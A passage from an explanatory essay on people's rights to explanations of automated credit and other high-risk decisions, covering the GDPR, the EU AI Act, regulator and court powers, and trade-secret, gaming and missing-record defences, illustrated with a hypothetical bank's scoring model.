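The right also applies only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, and the bank's loan officers formally make the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant could therefore cite the bank's 12 overrides in 1,000 refusals as evidence that the score usually decides the outcome.

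Article 86 of the AI Act may suit her better. It entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person made the final choice. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until then.

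### Regulators and courts

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. The maximum penalty under New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software is $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur. A large employer might pay that rather than comply, unless the city counted many instances.

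A regulator can obtain facts that a company would not publish, but confidentiality rules often prevent the regulator from disclosing them. The public may learn only that an investigation ended. Someone who complains to a regulator should therefore ask it to establish a specific fact, such as whether a bank counted overrides correctly, and to publish the answer without the underlying files.

Courts can compel the most detailed disclosure, but only to someone with a valid legal claim and only on matters relevant to that claim. Because of the relevance limit, the UnitedHealth order covered staff records but not the source code. Judges can also issue a protective order, which restricts sensitive documents to the other side's lawyers and experts. This makes disclosure easier to obtain but keeps more of the disclosed material from the public.

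### Trade secrets

xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. This is a serious argument in a competitive market. If a developer discovered that a little-known archive greatly improves its model's mathematics, a rival who read the archive's name could license it within weeks, without paying for the experiments that showed its value. The developer would then have less reason to run such experiments.

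The argument is much weaker for other structural facts. A rival bank could not copy the credit model just by learning that it predicts late payments or that managers overruled 12 refusals. Cofone recommends asking what a specific disclosure would compromise, because "it's proprietary" does not explain why a company should hide its error rates. He also finds the defence less convincing when a system is publicly funded or makes regulated decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. A supplier that developed a tool under a government contract may already have recovered its costs.

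Secrecy also lasts longer for decision systems than for most products. A competitor can buy a new engine and take it apart, so the maker's advantage fades. Nobody outside a bank can collect its past lending decisions and its borrowers' later payments, so a rival may never be able to reconstruct the bank's model. A legislature could limit how long the secrecy lasts, for example by requiring developers to publish detailed source lists two years after a model's release.

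Even a genuine trade secret seldom justifies withholding information from everyone. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot give such information a blanket exemption from disclosure. An auditor bound by confidentiality can also check the archive's contents without revealing the archive's name to a rival.

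### Gaming

Companies also say that people would manipulate a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone replies that this is possible only if people can change the feature in question, the change takes little effort or money, and it doesn't actually improve their standing. For example, if an applicant learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time, she has become a better borrower.

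The defence does hold for some features. Suppose the bank's model lowers an applicant's score by 0.03 if she has a landline, because people with landlines tend to have lived longer at one address. Last year, the bank refused 400 people without landlines whose scores were between 0.30 and 0.33. If it published this rule, all 400 could install a landline for a few dollars and qualify. Their average score was 0.315, so about 126 of them would still pay late, but the model would now predict only 114.

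The bank can reasonably keep that rule from applicants, but it should show the rule to an auditor. It might also look for a better measure, one that applicants cannot change quickly, such as how long they have lived at one address.

Applicants cannot manipulate most structural facts, such as the target, the training data, the model version or the rule about overrides. Knowing that the bank trained its model on loans from 2019 to 2023 does not help anyone obtain a loan they could not repay. A bank that cites gaming as a reason to withhold facts should therefore have to say which feature people would change, how hard that would be and how many decisions it could affect.

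### Records that do not exist

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to another Californian bill, AB 412, on the grounds that a company cannot disclose something it never wrote down. The bill would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin (2025) welcomed its one-year delay as a victory for small developers in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. When lawmakers took the bill up again, Mullin (2026) argued in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that the information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it.

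He is right that a developer with billions of pages could not compile a complete list of works and their owners. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so no register includes every work. A single web page can contain an article, a photograph and fifty comments, each with a different owner.

A developer that has kept its training data can answer the narrower question of whether a text supplied by an author appears in it. Banaei and colleagues searched OLMo's training data this way, without any record of who owned the texts. A law based on such requests would avoid most of the difficulty that Mullin describes, although a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the original data.

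The objection is also weak for the company's own decisions. Someone at the bank chose the target and set the cut-off, even if nobody recorded the reasons. Where records are missing, a legislature can require companies to keep them in future, since a data team can note its sources and filters as it works. A missing error rate is itself informative, because a bank that has never measured how often its model wrongly refuses people has no basis for saying that the model works well.

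### Testing the bank's replies

Suppose the applicant makes four requests and the bank refuses them all. She can test each reply separately:

| Request | Bank's reply | Does the defence hold? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event does the score predict? | Trade secret | No. A rival gains almost nothing from one sentence. | Complain to the data protection authority |
| How much does a landline count? | Gaming | Yes, against publication | Ask for an independent audit of that feature |
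| How many refusals did managers overrule? | No record | Only in part. Nobody keeps a total, but every override has a signature. | Ask the regulator to count a random sample |
| Did the bank train on my earlier loan? | No record | Not if it kept the training data, which it can search by customer number | Request her own data under the GDPR |

The third request would take the least work to settle. If reading each file takes three minutes, a regulator could check 300 refusals in 15 hours.
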